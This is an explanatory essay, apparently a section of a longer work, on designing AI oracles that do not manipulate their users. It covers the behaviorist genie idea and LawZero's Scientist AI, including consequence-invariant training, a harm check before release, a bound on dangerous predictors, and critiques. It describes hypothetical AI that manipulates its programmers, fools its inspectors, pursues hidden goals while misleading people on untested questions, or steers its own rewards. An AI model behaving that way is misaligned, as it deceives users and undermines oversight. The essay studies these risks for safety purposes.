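Premise 4 is that a capable system models its user well enough to find answers that work. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's idea for making this premise false. The AI would understand physical objects and technology very well, but could model minds only with an approved set of simple models. The name refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's mental lives.

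An AI that avoided modelling people would find it harder to manipulate its programmers, and would be less likely to create simulated people detailed enough to suffer. But it would need a reliable way to recognise when it was modelling a person, even indirectly, such as when it predicts something that people affect. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but they couldn't keep up if the AI started a new one every second.

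*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) argues that a system without models of humans would also be easier to check. Its example is an AI that designs a city's transport network. People will judge the design partly by whether it looks good, and a good appearance is better evidence of a good design if the AI knows little about what looks good to people. Suppose half of its designs are good, and all the good ones look good. If 5% of the bad ones also look good, a design that looks good has a 95% chance of being good. If the AI knows enough about its inspectors to make half of the bad ones look good, the chance falls to 67%.

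This doesn't remove the problem entirely. If people keep rejecting designs and modifying the AI until they like the result, they may end up selecting a version that fools them. *Thoughts on Human Models* considers this pressure weaker than the pressure from a search that directly uses a model of the inspectors.

The main drawback is that the oracle may explain things badly, because a good explanation depends on what the listener knows. A nurse who asks about a drug may need the maximum dose, while a patient may need to know that "twice a day" means twelve hours apart. An oracle that can't tell them apart will bore the nurse or leave the patient dangerously confused. It will also struggle to interpret vague questions. An AI that knew nothing about people couldn't even design the transport network well, since people will use it.

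A compromise would be to give the oracle a few fixed models of typical readers, such as a beginner and a specialist, and let the user choose one. The oracle could then explain things at a suitable level without predicting a particular person's fears or vanity. But a realistic model of a beginner might include a tendency to trust confident statements, which is enough to allow some kinds of manipulation.

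A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that people would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI which became dangerous as soon as it thought about people would have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a fair objection to relying on this restriction alone, but reducing the system's knowledge of people could still limit the damage from such a fault.

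The full restriction is hardly possible for present language models, because they learn from text that people wrote, much of it about other people. Developers can still withhold information about the individual user by removing profiles and memories of earlier conversations. But the chatbot in the thumbs-up experiments didn't need profiles to identify vulnerable users, only two messages, so removing this information would protect someone who asks a single question better than someone who talks for an hour. It also wouldn't prevent tricks that work on nearly everyone, such as sounding confident.

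## Predictors trained without regard to the effects of their predictions

Myopic training keeps later rewards out of each training step, but a company can bring them back by keeping whichever version of a system does best with its users. Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for an oracle with no incentive to influence its user, and it is meant to exclude such rewards from every stage of training and selection. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025.

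*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The AI is meant to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on building smarter AI safely. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggested that the AI could predict a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle's answers, such forecasts would describe a world the user isn't in. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues instead has the system predict what would happen if it released a particular answer.

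### Separating claims from facts

People write to persuade, entertain and sell, and a language model trained on their text can learn these habits along with the facts. Scientist AI therefore starts by rewriting its sources. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that someone said something at a particular time and place. For example, the dataset can truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, even though the claim is false.

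The system then estimates whether each claim is true, using the fact that someone made it as evidence. Suppose a company says its new pill cures colds, and the system initially gives this a 1% chance of being true. If companies say this about 90% of pills that work and 60% of pills that don't, the claim raises the chance only to 1.5%. Suppose an independent laboratory then reports a successful trial, and laboratories do so for 80% of pills that work and 5% of pills that don't. The chance rises to about 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

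This should make the system less likely to imitate manipulative text. It should also reduce sycophancy, because the system treats a user's stated opinion as one more claim. However, the 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

### Training towards a fixed target

The predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and gives a probability Q(y | x) that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor gives a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

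Its training target is the Bayesian posterior. To define this, designers start with a prior, P₀, which assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the world and favours simpler ones. They then reweight the explanations by how well each accounts for the dataset D. The target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The pill calculation did this with just two explanations. The training objective, J(Q), is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, so the target does too.

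Computing the exact posterior over so many explanations is infeasible, so the predictor must approximate it. A second network, the Explainer, generates unobserved facts that may be relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates how likely these are and uses them to improve its answer. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer's output must include the statement that the claim is true, so that the predictor also estimates how likely that is. Otherwise the predictor might learn what people say about a subject without learning what is true.

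### What consequence-invariant training excludes

Bengio and colleagues first define consequence-invariant training in words. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not favour or penalise a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers.

They also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabelled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

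J(σQ) = J(Q),

and a training step is exactly as likely to lead from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide which of two towns gets a hospital. One predictor gives the first town a 60% chance, and another gives the second town a 60% chance. Both are equally far from the correct 50%, so training must treat them alike. An objective that included a bonus for the first town getting the hospital would break this rule.

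The mathematical definition constrains training only where futures are interchangeable in this way. A bank run and an ordinary week are not interchangeable, so in most cases that matter the constraint has to come from the verbal requirement. Bengio and colleagues have not yet established exactly how the two versions relate, and they acknowledge that the mathematical one is difficult to test from a system's answers.

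A consequence-invariant predictor can still forecast how people will react to an answer. In the bank example, it would learn how likely a run becomes after each possible announcement. But training does not reward it for favouring the announcement that makes the outcome most predictable. Each possible announcement is a separate question with its own correct answer, and a correct answer for an announcement of 100% brings no more reward than a correct answer for an announcement of 10%.

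LawZero illustrates the difference with a footballer who has to forecast his own team's World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. The aim is a predictor that can correctly predict that this trick would work but has never been rewarded for using it.

The newspaper will print only one forecast, so it is hard to find out what would have happened if it had printed a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor on artificial examples of interventions. Developers could also set up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and add the results to the dataset.

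### Checking an answer before release

Ordinary code, which the paper calls the Scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. Programmers write this code, so other people can inspect the rules it follows. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the code asks the predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and if no answer does. It compares the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

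added risk = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it.

If the added risk reaches a chosen threshold, the user receives the word "noprediction" instead.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk would be about 3.7, and the code would withhold the answer at any sensible threshold.

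But small risks can add up. With a threshold of 0.2, fifty answers that each add 0.1 would all pass, but together they could raise a 1% chance of harm to 60%. Developers would have to check separately that a whole series of answers is safe.

The check also depends on the same predictor that produced the answer. If the predictor underestimates harm, the code will release dangerous answers.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

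Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of H above a chosen limit compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this definition. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, for three reasons:

1. The harms they consider require many errors that fit together. The predictor would have to keep judging dangerous answers safe, across many questions or many users.
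2. Few of the possible predictors with any given value of J make that particular combination of errors.
3. Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it has no direct reason to favour those few.

Suppose that the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 dangerous replies to each. For this harm to occur, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

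The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, turns the argument into a bound. Sort predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's values are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

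The proof is that within each band, training can raise the share of dangerous predictors to at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at random. It doesn't prove that C or R is small, and nobody can currently calculate either one. The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, which is only a reason to expect C to be small. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but those conditions have to include small values of C and R.

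### How strong the rarity argument is

The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is little protection by itself. Networks that play chess well are also extremely rare before training, but training produces them when good chess lowers the loss. The theorem accounts for this by comparing only predictors with similar values of J. The risk then depends on whether the features that training favours, such as a compact representation of people, tend to come with dangerous errors.

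The chatbot figure is also far too optimistic if the errors share a cause, as errors in neural networks often do. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has wrongly learned that gently worded replies are safe. That fault could produce all 10,000 errors, so the share of predictors that make all of them would be one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be common if the harmful errors barely affect J.

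They propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar values of J. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

A simpler argument in the paper does not use C and R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior. If the posterior's answers are safe with the harm check in place, the predictor's answers should become safe too. This supports the 2025 claim that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power, but it does not guarantee that a system will be safe once its training stops. The predictor also approaches the posterior only on the kinds of questions it usually gets, so it may remain confidently wrong about rare questions, including dangerous ones.

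### Goals inside the predictor

To predict people well, a network needs to model how they plan and deceive. Training might then produce a network that uses what it has learned about planning and deception to pursue a goal of its own. It could answer accurately almost all the time and mislead people only when that served the goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network's planning would either show up in the Explainer's suggestions or cause a pattern of errors that J penalises. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. These are reasons to expect hidden goals to be less likely, but they don't rule them out. Copies of one network might still follow the same plan without communicating. Training can also test only some of the possible questions, so a network that misleads people only on untested ones might incur almost no penalty.

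The paper acknowledges that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that the Explainer would not reveal them. This is part of the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

The experiments in which models learned to seek approval all used rewards or selection based on someone's reaction, so they provide little evidence about a predictor trained without either. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that random starting values are unlikely to contain a coherent goal and that the posterior doesn't contain one either, so a goal would have to arise partway through training. That makes a hidden goal less likely than under training on ratings, though nobody has measured by how much.

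### Retraining and choosing between versions

After a release, developers can record what happened, add those records to the dataset, and train a new predictor. The rules allow this, provided the new predictor is trained only to explain those records. This resembles the newspaper's repeated retraining, which didn't favour predictable outcomes.

Choosing between versions of a predictor by their results, however, can favour those that influence outcomes. Suppose two versions both forecast honestly in cases like the bank run, but one tends to settle on a 60% chance of a run and the other on 90%. Their average accuracy scores are 0.52 and 0.82. A developer who keeps the more accurate version therefore keeps the one that makes bank runs more likely. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection led learners to influence their own future rewards.

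Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing between versions of a predictor by their errors after release, and allow comparisons only on fixed data. That rule would be hard to maintain for years, because customers and regulators will want to see how accurate a system's real forecasts were, and a company with two systems will want to sell the one with the better record. The company could limit the damage by comparing the systems on questions that forecasts can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather, or on forecasts it kept secret until the outcome was known.

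### Who chooses among self-fulfilling answers

In the bank example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once announced. The predictor can report this, but the release code has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require the code to follow explicit rules that people have audited, and suggest preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. If no forecast would be correct once announced, the code would choose one that comes close to being correct.

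Fornasiere and colleagues mention another possible rule, which ignores the consequences and picks the least committal forecast. Here that would presumably be 60%, the forecast closest to an even chance. Announcing 60% would make a run six times as likely as announcing 10% would.

Under the first rule, the code selects an answer for its effect on its readers, which is what the predictor's training is meant to avoid. Here, though, people have chosen the effect, and others can examine their choice. Few would object to preventing a bank run, but an election forecast might help either candidate, and the designers would have to decide which result counted as harm.

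### Honest predictions in a manipulative product

The safety argument covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

- people who deliberately use honest predictions to cause harm
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged
- questions designed to trick the system
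- agents that developers build around the predictor
- several predictors that influence one another.

Excluding agents is especially important for preventing manipulation. Suppose a shop's program generates 1,000 sales messages, uses the predictor to estimate how likely a customer is to buy after reading each one, and sends the message with the highest probability. Every prediction may be honest, but the program as a whole is an optimising oracle that applies about ten bits of selection to its user's reaction. It will work better if the predictor models people more accurately.

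The harm check could block such questions if the designers counted this kind of selling as harm, but the theorem gives no protection, because a single persuasive message can succeed without coordinated errors. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to the system will need to be restricted and regulated. They hope it might be enough for a public version to let users ask only about facts and to bar questions about how agents would behave. Taken literally, the second limit would also prevent the café owner from asking whether customers would come to a second branch.

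If she could ask whether the branch would make a profit, she would get a probability that doesn't depend on her rating, which removes the incentive to flatter her with the number. She would probably also want reasons, which the Explainer can supply. Fornasiere and colleagues think the component that generates reasoning doesn't have to be neutral, because the predictor can judge whether that component's arguments hold up. But if the predictor checked only whether each statement was true, it would miss explanations that mislead by omission, as the flattering answer did. And if a company kept the explanations users liked best, it would again be selecting text for its effect on readers.

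### Keeping up with systems trained by reward

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal on the forum LessWrong, raises two problems. The first is that an oracle asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. In the 2026 design, the predictor only estimates whether a statement is true, but a user could still ask whether such an agent would find a cure. An honest "yes" might be dangerous, so the harm check and the people who read the answer have to deal with this problem.

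The second problem is competitiveness. According to the critique, an AI that can't explore will always lag behind one that can, because an AI can't learn what causes what from data without either experiments or assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to make, for example that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on these assumptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

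This seems too pessimistic, because the dataset can include past experiments, and people can run new ones that the system helps design. But the system does not seek out missing evidence itself. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions. An agent that could immediately run an experiment to decide between them would often learn faster.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle do anything a language model can do by predicting, using the same data and computing power. They have not tested this, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. Their design also requires training a new model on rewritten data instead of starting from an existing language model.

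Scale matters even if Scientist AI only monitors other systems. Bengio said such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero launched with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. It hoped a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components.

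In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a monitor for other AI systems. According to the critique, the short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to fine-tune a language model to anticipate what might go wrong with a user's request. A monitor built that way could be useful, but the safety argument for Scientist AI would not apply to it, because the language model would already have learned from ordinary human text and possibly from users' ratings.
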